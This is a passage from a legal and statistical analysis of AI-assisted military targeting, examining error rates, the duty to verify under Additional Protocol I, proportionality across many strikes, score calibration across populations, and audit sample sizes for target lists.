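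A list that is 90% right does very well by these tiers, and so does a much worse one. In the earlier illustration of a list of 30,000 names, 35% of the last 10,000 were wrong, but each was still more likely than not to be a lawful target. A preponderance test applied name by name would approve all 10,000, including 3,500 protected people. If the tiers set a minimum amount of information, a commander who meets them still has a lot to check under the duty to verify.

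The philosopher and lawyer Adil Haque sets a higher minimum. The evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is protected, and it must be substantial enough to justify forming a belief at all. Above that minimum, the certainty required rises as the danger of sparing the target falls. A reasonable belief might be enough to attack an insurgent leader when waiting is impossible, while attacking a member who does minor administrative work might require near certainty. Haque defends this by arguing that mistakenly killing an innocent person is worse than mistakenly sparing someone who may kill.

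A one-in-ten error share would therefore rule out most attacks on clerks and junior members, and might allow some on commanders. Haque's second condition also matters for software. A man may score highly only because he changes phones often and belongs to a suspect WhatsApp group. Even if nine in ten people with that score are militants, an analyst could reasonably think those two facts are too little evidence to believe that he is one.

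Schmitt and Schauss use a formula instead. An attack passes if the value of its intended effect, multiplied by the chance of achieving it, exceeds the harm of hitting the wrong target, multiplied by the chance of doing so. The chance of achieving the effect is the product of three factors: the chance that the target is correctly identified, the chance that the strike kills or destroys it, and how far its loss would bring about the intended effect. For example, killing a commander whom the group replaces within a day may achieve little.

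For a person, the chance that the strike kills is about the same whoever he is, so it cancels out. Call the chance of a wrong target *w* and the third factor *n*. The test then becomes:

(1 − *w*) × *n* × value of the effect > *w* × harm of killing the wrong person

The table shows how many times worse a wrong killing can be than a successful one is valuable before the attack fails the test.

| Chance that the target is wrong | Killing always has the intended effect (*n* = 1) | Killing has half the intended effect (*n* = 0.5) |
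|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times | 50 times |
| 10% | 9 times | 4.5 times |
| 35% | 1.9 times | 0.9 times |
| 70% | 0.4 times | 0.2 times |

When the error share is one in ten, an officer who considers killing a protected person 20 times as bad as killing this militant is useful should not attack. An officer who considers it only five times as bad may attack, provided that the militant's death will have its full effect. The formula shows where the two officers disagree but doesn't settle the disagreement, because the law doesn't set these values.

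If the target is valuable enough, an attack can also satisfy the inequality when the person is probably a civilian. With a 70% chance that the person is a civilian, an attack passes if the target is worth three times the harm of a mistake. That is difficult to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status, and Haque's floor would rule it out. Schmitt and Schauss accept that speculation is never enough, and they warn against applying the formula mechanically. They offer it as a way to think about doubt and decline to say how much certainty a commander needs.

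There are serious reasons not to set a numerical threshold. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions, says the standard must reflect the certainty that attackers can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, considering the intelligence they have, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do. A threshold strict enough for a planned strike on a house could leave soldiers under fire unable to defend themselves, while one loose enough for a firefight would allow planned strikes on houses with too little certainty. A number can also make a decision seem better founded than it is. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that reliance on computation can displace the qualitative judgment that lawful decisions need.

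Refusing to set a number also causes problems. In the Lieber Institute's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, a military lawyer objects to having to tell commanders to presume that a target is a civilian in case of doubt, without being able to say what overcomes the presumption. Software adds to the problem because somebody has to choose its threshold, and if lawyers decline to discuss a number, a developer or an intelligence officer will pick one.

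### Does the error rate decide a single case?

A general error rate gives the probability that a recommendation is wrong when the reviewer knows nothing else about it, so it does not determine whether a particular target is lawful. New information changes that probability. Learning that the target's brother now uses the target's phone could lower the chance that a recommendation is right from 90% to 50% or less, while independent evidence against the target could remove nearly all the doubt.

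If nobody examines a file, however, the commander has only the general error rate to go on. Suppose he approves 1,000 recommendations without looking at any of them. He can honestly say that each one is probably lawful, but he also knows that about 100 of them are not. L. Jonathan Cohen described a similar puzzle in the philosophy of law in 1977. If 499 of 1,000 spectators at a rodeo paid and the rest climbed the fence, any given spectator probably didn't pay, but most people think it would be unjust to hold all of them liable on that basis, and courts want evidence about the individual.

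Soldiers often have to act on less evidence than a court would want. But the duty to verify, like a trial, seems to require some evidence about the particular target beyond its presence on a list. An attacker who relies only on the list's overall accuracy rate treats the information that prompted the check as if it were the result.

The general error rate is also legally relevant because it is part of the information available to the commander, who can use it to judge how useful a check would be. Skipping a second look might be defensible if one recommendation in 10,000 were wrong, but if one in ten is wrong, checking ten files carefully should, on average, find a protected person or building.

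### What counts as feasible

States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, considering all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. Soldiers under fire from a building may have only seconds, and the Manual cites troops in contact with the enemy as an example of when the need to respond limits the precautions they can take. These soldiers usually have good evidence, because they can see where the shots come from. A planner who puts a warehouse on a target list months before a war has weaker evidence but far more time to check it.

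The Manual's examples of feasible precautions fit planned attacks well. They include checking how reliable the underlying information is, comparing locations with no-strike lists, gathering more intelligence, and reviewing previously approved targets "at reasonable intervals". *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former American intelligence analyst who said that internal rules required a review of developed targets every three to five years, and that his agency fell far behind. A force that set its own timetable and had years to meet it, as with the records behind the Minab strike, would struggle to argue that the review was not feasible.

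Dynamic targets, which appear while aircraft are in the air, fall in between. A ten-minute review is justified for a rocket launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, but not for a suspected militant who sleeps in the same house every night, even if the software shows both on the same screen.

Human Rights Watch argues that a party cannot "manufacture the very time pressure" that it later uses as an excuse. The wording of Article 57 supports this. An analyst who has 20 seconds for each file may be unable to do more, but the people who set that limit also planned the attack. What was feasible for them depends on whether they could have assigned more staff, started earlier or attacked fewer targets that day.

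The argument has a limit, because speed can be a military need. An opening attack may have to hit hundreds of air-defence sites within hours, before the enemy can move or use them, and delay could cost lives on both sides. Such a need is one of the military considerations in judging what is feasible, but it has to exist for the target in question. The need to destroy missile launchers quickly does not justify rushing a decision about a storehouse that could be attacked days later.

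Some military lawyers are moving towards a more permissive reading. The Manual adds that the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance", including in high-intensity conflict. Modirzadeh (2025) describes an effort to prepare legal advice for large wars against powerful enemies. Its proponents want to avoid legal interpretations that would impose limits they consider unsustainable in such wars. She warns that this would cause extreme harm to civilians. The proponents could reply that rules no army can follow in a major war will protect nobody. That concern is fair in a war for survival, but weaker in a campaign where the attacker controls the skies and can choose when to strike.

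The duty to take feasible precautions also covers reviewers' weaknesses. The Manual treats measures against cognitive bias, such as training, as going beyond what the law requires. The Lieber Institute's commentary on the 2023 amendments argues instead that if a force knows a bias leads to mistaken targets and knows how to reduce it, doing so is part of taking feasible precautions. On that reasoning, armed forces that know about the experiments on automation bias cannot treat a reviewer's signature as sufficient verification.

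### Wolf's stages of verification

Most legal writing on decision-support systems focuses on the person who approves the target. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, asks what else a force must do. He uses the reported workings of Lavender and Where's Daddy? as an example, without assuming the reports are accurate, and divides the process into stages where an error can enter.

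The first is legal qualification, in which people decide which groups may be attacked, such as active members of an armed group's military wing. Software plays little part in this, but a mistake affects everyone in the category.

Next, the force chooses a classification method, such as analysts alone or analysts with software. If the slower method wrongly selects fewer civilians, choosing it is a possible precaution. Wolf stresses that software is not necessarily less accurate.

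The force then chooses the features for recognising members of the group. Some features are the legal reason for the attack, such as carrying ammunition to fighters. Others are proxies, which only tend to go with membership. A uniform is a good proxy in a war between regular armies. Where fighters don't wear uniforms, software combines many weak proxies. In Wolf's illustration, someone who shows all ten features has a 90% probability of belonging to the group, while for someone who shows nine the probability is 80% or 75%, depending on which is missing.

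The commander's first precaution at this point is to measure how often the combination is wrong. Without that figure, nobody can know whether the method distinguishes civilians from fighters well enough to be lawful, or how much an improvement would help. An extremely high error rate that reviewers don't correct could make the method indiscriminate, which is illegal however hard it would be to do better.

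The next question is where to set the threshold for a match. Wolf imagines a full match that is right 99% of the time but finds only half of the real targets. Accepting partial matches finds more targets but also adds civilians to the list. A commander who wants to accept them has to justify the share of errors among the added names, which is higher than the average for the whole list.

Wolf takes Lavender's rating of 1 to 100 to express a probability, although no public evidence shows that the developers calibrated it.

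At the next stage, human reviewers can judge from the software's own data whether the result seems plausible, or they can apply a test that the software has not used. The second approach is more promising if the new test separates fighters from civilians. The reported check on sex could not do this among the men on Lavender's list.

Finally, the force has to find the person on the list and confirm his identity. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers this stage too, since careful classification would be worthless if an attacker could then be careless about identity. In his example, planners correctly judge a factory to be military, but pilots fly so high that they mistake a civilian factory for it and attack that instead. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for another building.

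At every stage Wolf compares the civilian lives a measure would save with its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets. Halving the error rate is worth more when the rate is high or the software makes many recommendations. Across 1,000 recommendations, it prevents 100 errors if 20% are wrong and five if 1% are. Across 20,000 recommendations, halving a 1% error rate prevents 100 errors. A force that expands its list therefore has a stronger duty to improve its software, since an improvement costs about the same whatever the length of the list.

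The main weakness of this approach is that the attacker does the weighing. Wolf notes that the proportionality rule does not govern the comparison, but he gives no other measure of how much delay a saved life is worth. Two armies could follow his steps conscientiously and reach very different thresholds.

### Speed, error and bias together

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) are less confident that precautions can keep up. They challenge the idea that these systems merely assist a human decision. Drawing on reports of Israel's use of them since October 2023, they argue that the software has become part of identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that it may limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences. Their main concerns are speed and scale, system error, and cognitive bias, especially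 in combination.

The earlier illustration of human review shows how higher volume and weaker review compound each other. Out of 1,000 recommendations with 100 errors, a good reviewer (a d′ of 2) who approves 95% of the right ones also approves 36 wrong ones. If haste and trust in the machine reduce the reviewer's d′ to 1, and the software produces 5,000 recommendations at the same accuracy, the number of wrong approvals rises to 370. The larger volume alone would raise it to 180, and the weaker review alone to 74.

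Woodcock and Dorsey add that the pace can change the standard itself. They say the law depends on friction, the delays that give people room to doubt and to check. If armies get used to approving targets in minutes, a review that short could come to seem reasonable just because it is common. They cite reports that the United States aims to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour.

This danger is plausible, but it's a prediction about how courts and armies will behave. The law does not forbid speed in itself, and Dorsey and Bo's case study relies on reports about Gaza that the Israeli military disputes. An article in JUSTICE, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, maintains that Israel uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering phase, and that later stages include corroboration and review by legal advisers. If those checks happen as described, the attack should be judged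 on the whole process, but checks that take seconds or reuse the same data add little to the verification that Article 57 requires.

### Reasonable conduct or accurate results

The strongest reply to these concerns is that the law regulates conduct and does not guarantee results. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, makes this argument about autonomous weapons in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). Commanders must make reasonable, good-faith assessments from the information they have or should have. They are not automatically liable for every civilian they harm, and long-range weapons have always involved uncertainty about what will be at the target when they land.

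Trumbull imagines a drone that recognises enemy armoured vehicles 99% of the time but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. He argues that a commander could still use the drone lawfully by sending it out at night, when buses are empty and parked, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools.

The example works because the commander changes what the drone will encounter. Suppose an area contains 50 armoured vehicles and, during the day, 200 school buses. The drone would attack about 50 vehicles and 20 buses, so 29% of its attacks would be mistakes. If the commander's precautions leave only five buses within its reach, it would attack one bus every two missions on average, and about 1% of its attacks would be mistakes. Only the second use looks reasonable, although the software is the same in both.

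The reply is legally correct. A wrong strike doesn't prove a violation, and a system that errs one time in ten is not unlawful for that reason alone. But Trumbull's commander can act reasonably only because testers have told him about the buses. The standard includes what commanders should have known, so a force cannot protect itself by not measuring its software's errors. Measuring them is evidently feasible, even in wartime. According to the officers who described Lavender, their colleagues did it by checking several hundred names by hand.

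## Does proportionality look at one attack or at the total harm from errors?

A force that has measured its error rate knows roughly how many protected people it will attack by mistake. It may be hard to weigh their deaths against the military gain under the proportionality rule, because lawyers usually apply the rule to one attack at a time and its wording fits people near a lawful target better than people the attacker has mistaken for one.

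### The wording of the rule

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I treats disproportionate attacks as a type of indiscriminate attack, and Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide on attacks to refrain from launching disproportionate ones. Both provisions apply to an attack that "may be expected to cause" incidental civilian deaths, injuries or damage that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule is also part of customary law, so it binds states that have not joined the Protocol.

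"Expected" harm is what a reasonable person in the attacker's position should have foreseen. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, explains that attackers must use the information they have or could reasonably get. They must also use any extra knowledge they have, so a measured error rate would count. The drafters chose "expected to cause" over "create a risk of", although Schmitt and Schauss note that the drafters' rapporteur could not explain the difference. The rejected phrase would more clearly have covered a one-in-ten chance of killing the wrong man.

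The military advantage must be "concrete and direct", which rules out political gains, lower civilian morale and anything speculative. Gillard finds no matching limit on civilian harm. If bombing a power station foreseeably stops water purification and people then fall ill, their illness counts as civilian harm, even though it is several steps removed from the explosion.

The Protocol does not define how much harm is "excessive". Gillard takes the easy cases from military manuals. Bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city would be excessive, but hitting an ammunition depot beside a farmer ploughing his field would not. Between these extremes, commanders have a lot of room for judgment. In 2010 Germany's federal prosecutor declined to bring charges over a NATO strike on two stolen fuel tankers in Afghanistan, reasoning that even several dozen foreseeable civilian deaths would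 not have been out of proportion to stopping the tankers and disrupting the local Taliban command. Lawyers also disagree about how large the imbalance must be. Schmitt and Schauss require a significant one, but Gillard finds no such requirement in the rule.

### One strike, or the attack as a whole

Both articles refer to a single attack. Ten states, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Australia, declared when they ratified the Protocol that the advantage to consider is the one anticipated from the attack as a whole and not from isolated parts of it. The United States and Israel, which have not joined the Protocol, have said much the same.

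Gillard treats several strikes as one attack if the advantage of one depends on the others. Destroying one anti-aircraft site may achieve little unless the attacker also destroys the sites around it, so the strikes on all of them count as one attack. Similarly, the diversionary raids on the Pas de Calais in 1944 made military sense only as part of the Normandy landings. Gillard's *Reflections on “Incidental Harm”* (2018) reports agreement that an entire campaign is too large a unit. Harm and advantage must be measured over the same unit, so an attacker who counts the advantage of 40 strikes must also count the harm from all 40.

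Suppose a force attacks 40 air-defence sites together to open a route for its aircraft, and 5% of the entries on its target list are wrong. A planner who assesses each site alone sees a small risk and may dismiss it. Across all 40 sites, however, the expected number of wrong ones is two, and there is an 87% chance of at least one. The planner should therefore expect harm at civilian sites, even without knowing which ones they are.

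A list of junior militants is different, because killing one of them rarely depends on killing another. Each strike is then a separate attack with its own small risk of error. A force could answer that it wants to wear down the whole group, but it would then have to count the harm from the whole series of strikes. That would soon become the campaign-wide assessment that lawyers have ruled out.

### The case for adding up the harm

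The best-known argument for adding up harm across separate attacks comes from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In its 2000 judgment in the Kupreškić case, a trial chamber suggested that repeated attacks in the "grey area between indisputable legality and unlawfulness" might be unlawful because of their cumulative harm. Gillard finds little, if any, support for this and objects that attacks that are lawful individually could become unlawful together. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor also criticized the chamber's suggestion.

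If both harm and advantage are added up, arithmetic supports Gillard. Suppose a commander may accept at most one civilian death per lawful target killed. If no strike exceeds that limit, 1,000 strikes together can't exceed it, and the same is true of any other ratio.

The total can still matter if harm compounds or the military advantage shrinks. In Gillard's example, if earlier attacks have damaged water treatment plants, further damage is more serious than it would have been at the start. Similarly, after mistaken strikes on two of a town's three bakeries, losing the third would be worse than losing the first. The advantage shrinks when an armed group replaces its dead or when only minor members remain. A commander can take both into account when judging the next strike on its own, but only if someone keeps track of the earlier ones.

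Some researchers think this is not enough. A research project listed on the site TREA calls the law's focus on individual attacks a blind spot and proposes a standard of "strategic proportionality". Warring parties would have to weigh cumulative civilian harm against clearly defined strategic objectives, in addition to meeting the present rules. This implies that the present rules do not require such weighing. Diamond and van Benthem examine how far existing law already addresses cumulative mental harm, which may well build up over months of bombardment in a way that no single strike explains. They consider the ban on excessive harm, the duty of constant care and the general protection of civilians, and argue that warring parties must set up a framework for putting these protections into practice.

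A campaign-wide test could also make the law weaker. An article in JUSTICE warns that states would generally prefer one, because attacks that cause little civilian harm could then offset attacks that cause a great deal. Under the illustrative limit above, suppose that 99 strikes carry an expected 0.1 civilian deaths each, and that one more kills 50 civilians to reach a minor fighter. The campaign passes, with about 60 deaths for 100 targets, although the last strike is at 50 times the limit. The article makes the same objection to justifying deaths today by the lives they might save later in the war. A cumulative test is therefore safe only as an addition to the test for each attack, as in the proposal for strategic proportionality.

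### Is the wrong person "incidental" harm?

These arguments mostly concern bystanders. A man whom software wrongly lists as a militant is the target of the strike, so his death may not count as incidental harm.

For Gillard, harm is incidental only if it occurs in an attack directed against a military objective. In the trial of Stanislav Galić, the judges considered an attack on a crowd of about 200 people, many of them children, at a football match in Sarajevo. Soldiers were in the crowd, and the judges found that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive, but they found no clear sign that the attackers knew about the soldiers. Gillard comments that without a military objective the attack was unlawful anyway, so the judges did not need to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

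Two scholars disagree about when civilian harm counts as "incidental". Daniele (2024), in *Incidentality of the civilian harm in international humanitarian law*, argues that lawyers should read the word strictly, as the dividing line between distinction and proportionality, so that civilian harm is incidental only if it is the lesser effect of an attack. Sari, in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, replies that harm is incidental if it is an undesired consequence of attacking a military objective, regardless of the numbers. Daniele (2026), in *A rejoinder to the incidental civilian harm debate, part II*, rejects this definition because it would cover people whom the attacker knowingly and willingly kills, as long as he doesn't desire their deaths.

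Daniele and Sari's main example is a tower block full of civilians with an enemy unit in the basement. Daniele would call bombing it indiscriminate without weighing the civilian harm against the military advantage. Sari (2026), in *What We Are Really Arguing About*, would apply that proportionality test and expects the attack to fail it almost every time.

Mistaken identity is different because nobody at the scene is a lawful target. In hindsight, the man's death is the main effect of an attack that had no military objective, so neither scholar's definition fits it. But proportionality depends on what the attacker expects beforehand, when the commander sees a 90% chance of killing a militant and a 10% chance of killing a civilian whose death nobody wants, so the possible civilian death looks incidental in Sari's sense.

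Schmitt and Schauss avoid the difficulty by weighing the risk of misidentification earlier, when the commander decides whether the target is lawful. This protects civilians better, because an attack fails that first test as soon as the harm of a possible mistake outweighs the expected gain, whereas it fails the proportionality test only if the harm is excessive. Treating mistaken identity purely as a question of proportionality would therefore weaken the protection of people on the list, but it would not do so to count the risk again under proportionality after the target has passed the first test.

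### Putting the error rate into the expected harm

Suppose a known error rate must count toward expected civilian harm. A strike on one person who is alone, with a 10% chance of misidentification, has an expected toll of 0.1 civilian deaths. Over 1,000 such strikes, the expected toll is 100.

Cluster munitions offer a precedent for counting harm in this way. Nobody can know in advance which of the small bombs inside will fail to explode and later injure a civilian. But Gillard writes that attackers should consider the expected failure rate and where the bombs will land, because the likelihood of harm determines its weight. The comparison is imperfect, since an attacker who uses cluster munitions is still supposed to have a lawful target, but it shows that attackers can count a harm without knowing whom it will strike.

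Not all experts agree that uncertain harm should be discounted by its probability. Schmitt and Schauss describe a split in the group behind the Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law on cyber operations. Most of the group thought that harm counts in full if it is reasonably expected and not at all if it is merely speculative. The experts behind a manual on air and missile warfare put the dividing line at "more likely than not".

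Under the "more likely than not" test, each strike's 10% risk of killing one civilian counts as zero, so the total expected harm from 1,000 strikes is also zero. If a measured 10% risk is enough for harm to be "expected", the majority's approach counts one death per strike, or 1,000 in total. Weighting by probability gives 100, the only total that matches the number of deaths the strikes would cause on average. Schmitt and Schauss side with the minority who favoured weighting. They argue that ignoring unlikely harm disregards a real risk to civilians, and that counting it in full would restrict attacks too much.

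Their formula for a disproportionate attack applies probabilities to both sides:

sum of (value of each civilian or object × probability of harm) is excessive relative to (value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it)

As in their test for whether a target is lawful, the probability of achieving the effect includes the chance that the target is correctly identified. A 10% chance of error therefore adds 0.1 expected civilian deaths and cuts the expected advantage by a tenth. Prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal similarly argued in the Gotovina case that the advantage depends on the likelihood of hitting the target. The case concerned shells fired at an apartment from about 25 kilometres away. The trial judges found that attack excessive, but the appeals chamber rejected their analysis, so the case set no clear precedent.

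The table shows the expected civilian deaths for each lawful target killed if a strike kills everyone present. The last column is for strikes where two relatives are at home with the target.

| Error share | Target alone | Target with two relatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 35% | 0.54 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 5.0 |

If two relatives are present at each strike and 10% of targets are wrongly identified as militants, 1,000 strikes would kill about 2,100 civilians and 900 militants. A planner who ignored errors would expect 2,000 and 1,000. Correcting for errors is worthwhile, and the correction is large at higher error rates, but it would rarely rule out a strike on a person who is alone. Even if 35% of the targets were wrongly identified, striking them alone would kill about one civilian for every two militants, and the German prosecutor was prepared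 to accept several dozen civilian deaths for two tankers and a regional commander. Proportionality is therefore unlikely to keep inaccurate lists out of use.

### Casualty limits and the objection to numbers

Some forces limit how many civilian deaths an officer may accept in a strike without asking a superior. American forces called their limit the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, and had dropped it from their doctrine by 2018. These limits are policy and can be stricter than the law. Gillard mentions that NATO allowed zero civilian casualties in its 2011 campaign in Libya. They can also be loose. The officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF says it assesses each strike separately.

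Such a limit counts the people around the target and assumes the target is a legitimate one. In the illustration, each of the 1,000 strikes targets a person who is alone, so all of them would comply with a limit of zero, but together they would kill about 100 civilians.

The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that AI tools may reduce proportionality to computation and displace the judgement, ethical deliberation and legal reasoning that commanders should apply to each decision. Dorsey sees casualty limits as part of a longer trend towards turning such judgements into thresholds and statistical models. An algorithm could then seem to justify a strike that the law forbids. For example, an officer with a limit of 15 deaths may come to regard 14 as acceptable without asking what the strike is for.

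The reply is that a commander who refuses to state a probability still acts on one. Anyone who approves an unchecked list that is 10% wrong accepts that risk, and the same 100 people die whether or not the error rate is recorded. Schmitt and Schauss note that commanders already rely on likelihoods when they estimate harm, using factors such as distance from the blast, population density and building strength. Gillard thinks that such estimates should inform commanders but can't determine whether the harm is excessive.

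Dorsey's objection is more convincing against casualty limits than against error rates. A limit suggests an acceptable amount of harm before anyone has examined the particular strike. An error rate describes a target list and leaves open whether to use it. The rate can still mislead, because it may not hold for the next list and because officers may neglect harms that have no number, such as a family's loss of its home. Those are reasons to question the rate and consider other harms too, but omitting it would hide the mistakes most likely to go uncounted.

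### When would a list be indiscriminate?

Article 51(4) describes three kinds of indiscriminate attack: those not directed at a specific military objective, those that use a weapon or method that can't be so directed, and those whose effects the attacker can't limit as the Protocol requires. A guided bomb that kills the wrong man still lands where the attacker sent it, so the weapon isn't what would make the attack indiscriminate. The indiscriminate "method" would have to be the whole procedure of choosing people by score and attacking them with little checking. Wolf accepts that a method could be unlawful for this reason, but neither Wolf nor the Protocol specifies how high the error rate would have to be.

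A sensible warning line for a target list is an error rate of 50%. Above that, any given person on the list is more likely protected than not, and it becomes hard to say that the attacks are directed at military objectives. Requiring only that the list beat chance would be far too weak a test. If 30,000 of 500,000 people are lawful targets, choosing at random would be wrong 94% of the time, and a list that bad makes no distinction at all. In the earlier SKYNET illustration, the software did thousands of times better than random choice, but 90% of the phones it flagged still belonged to people who were not couriers. Nobody could seriously claim that attacking the owners of all the flagged phones distinguishes fighters from civilians.

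A list that is 10% wrong is well below that line, so its error share alone would probably not make attacks based on it indiscriminate. The attacker's efforts to deal with the errors may matter more. Sari argues that failing to take feasible steps to limit civilian harm should itself make an attack indiscriminate, under the third part of Article 51(4). His argument concerns the choice of weapons and methods, but one could extend it to identity checks. A force that skipped an easy check on a list that was 10% wrong would then be in a worse legal position than one that had done everything it could with a list that was 15% wrong. This is one scholar's reading, and courts have not settled the point.

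Daniele argues that virtual certainty of killing civilians is enough for the war crime of directing attacks against them. A commander who approves 1,000 unchecked names, knowing that 10% are wrong, is virtually certain that some are civilians, though the chance for each name is only one in ten. So criminal liability could also depend on whether a court looks at the single approval or at each strike. Sari objects that virtual certainty matters only once it is clear what the attack was directed at, but accepts that a court may infer the attacker's aim from objective signs, above all from whether the attacker took precautions. A commander who knows that one name in ten is wrong and makes no effort to find out which would have trouble arguing that the deaths were unwanted.

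### Precautions across many attacks

The duty to take precautions deals with accumulated error better than proportionality does, because it applies even when the harm is not excessive. Under proportionality, a commander asks whether 100 expected civilian deaths are excessive compared with the gain from 900 correct strikes, and they may not be. Under Article 57, the commander must also ask whether the force could feasibly cut the 100 deaths to 50. If so, the force must do it, even if 100 deaths would be proportionate. The ICRC likewise describes incidental harm as potentially lawful where the attacker has taken all feasible precautions. Gillard rejects the cumulative reading of proportionality but suggests that repeated high civilian harm may raise the question of whether the attacker is taking the precautions that Article 57 requires.

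The duty to take precautions should count accumulated harm because many precautions serve more than one attack. Suppose that 20 extra analysts working for a month could catch half of the 100 wrong names on a list of 1,000, saving about 50 people. That is 0.05 of a life per strike, and a commander who looked at each strike alone could call the expense unreasonable. But the force would hire the analysts for the whole list, so it should judge their value over the whole list. The duty of constant care, which is not limited to attacks, supports this.

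The weakness of the duty to take precautions is that it requires only what is "feasible". A force with few analysts and little time can say that it has done all it could, however many mistakes remain. The ban on excessive harm has no such exception, so the force must call off a strike that would still be disproportionate after every feasible check.

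## What calibration, pace and amount of review would the law require?

No treaty specifies how well targeting software must be calibrated, how many targets a force may approve in a day, or how long anyone must spend reviewing each one. Any such number has to be derived from the duty in Article 57 to do everything feasible to verify targets, and it holds only under the assumptions used to derive it.

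The most important assumption is that the duty covers how a force organises its checking as well as each check. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia gives this some support. Wolf quotes it as writing that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets. If the duty does extend that far, a force that could measure its software's errors, slow its approvals or add a check with little military disadvantage would have to do so, because Wolf's test of feasibility weighs the civilians a measure would save against the military disadvantage it would cause. A government that reads Article 57 as a rule about single decisions would accept a much narrower duty.

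### When a score of 90% means 32%

Commanders rely on the software's scores, if only because the scores determine which files reach them, so verifying a target includes knowing how reliable its score is. A force can check this by sorting the software's recommendations into score bands, investigating a random sample from each band with evidence the software did not use, and comparing the results with the scores.

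| Average score in the band | Cases investigated | Right if the scores are calibrated | Found to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 200 | 130 | 124 (62%) |
| 85% | 200 | 170 | 150 (75%) |
| 95% | 200 | 190 | 164 (82%) |

The result for the lowest band could easily be chance. But 18% of the recommendations in the top band are wrong, compared with the 5% the scores imply, and chance can't explain a gap that large. A commander who approved top-band recommendations with little checking would be relying on the software where its scores were least accurate.

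The force also has to check calibration in each place separately. Suppose recommendations scored at 90% are right 98% of the time in one city and 82% in another. If the two cities supply equal numbers of cases, the combined figure is 90% and the software looks perfectly calibrated.

Scores can go wrong in a new place even if the software works as well as before, because the base rate is different. Suppose developers calibrated the software where half of all candidates were lawful targets. A score of 90% there means odds of 9 to 1. The odds started at 1 to 1, so the evidence multiplied them by nine. Where only 5% of candidates are lawful targets, the odds start at 1 to 19 and the same evidence raises them to 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a paper on medical prediction, derives the general rule:

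new odds = old odds × (base-rate odds in the new place ÷ base-rate odds in the old place)

A recommendation would need an original score of about 99.4% to have a 90% chance of being right in the new place. The accuracy of this correction depends on the estimate of the new base rate. If the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, a recommendation scored at 90% could have anywhere from a 16% to a 50% chance of being right.

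The correction also assumes what statisticians call label shift. As *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) explains, the mix of the two groups may change from one place to another, but the features within each group must stay the same. In targeting, fighters in the new place must look like fighters in the old one, and civilians like civilians. Wolf gives an example where this fails. Software trained on fighters from one ethnic group and civilians from another may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter. It will then flag many civilians in a region where they belong to the fighters' ethnic group, and adjusting for the base rate won't fix that.

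*MASH-Bench* (2026) shows how badly the correction can fail. It tested a classifier of mass-shooting risk on a new data source and corrected the scores using the true base rate there, which no force would know in practice. Recall and precision in the highest-risk category stayed at zero in all five runs, because the scores no longer contained any useful information. This is an extreme case from another field, but it suggests that a force should test its software in each new place before trusting corrected scores.

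Calibration also goes out of date. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* warns that training data can quickly lose their value once a conflict begins, because each side tries to act unpredictably, and that models may then need re-evaluation or retraining. Evacuating a district can change its base rate within days. A sensible rule would require checking calibration again whenever the force moves to a new area, the population moves, or someone changes the approval threshold.

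Good calibration is not enough to make a list lawful. Software that gave everyone in a population a score equal to the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying targets. A commander can use well-calibrated scores to judge how large the risk is, but not how much risk is acceptable.

### How many cases an audit needs

An audit measures the share of errors directly. Investigators take a random sample of the recommendations that passed review, examine each one thoroughly and count the wrong ones. The legal argument for audits depends on a force having the time and staff to do them. That is plausible for a campaign planned over months, since Israeli staff reportedly checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand during a war.

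If a share *p* of the recommendations is wrong, the chance that *n* random cases are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an error rate of 1%, this chance falls below 5% at 299 cases. So if investigators find no errors in 299 random cases, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*, a guide for industrial quality control, gives the same sample size for testing manufactured goods.

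| Random cases, no errors found | Error share if the audit detects every error | Error share if it detects half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | below 10% | below 20% |
| 299 | below 1% | below 2% |
| 2,995 | below 0.1% | below 0.2% |

The last column matters because auditors miss errors too, especially if they consult the same intelligence as the software. An audit that detects half the errors needs 598 clean cases to show an error share below 1%. A force can estimate its auditors' detection rate by planting known errors among the cases.

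A rule that allows no errors also fails many good lists. If 0.1% of a list is wrong, a random sample of 299 cases has a 26% chance of including an error. Allowing one error in 473 cases gives the same assurance that less than 1% of the list is wrong, and a list that is 0.1% wrong would pass 92% of the time.

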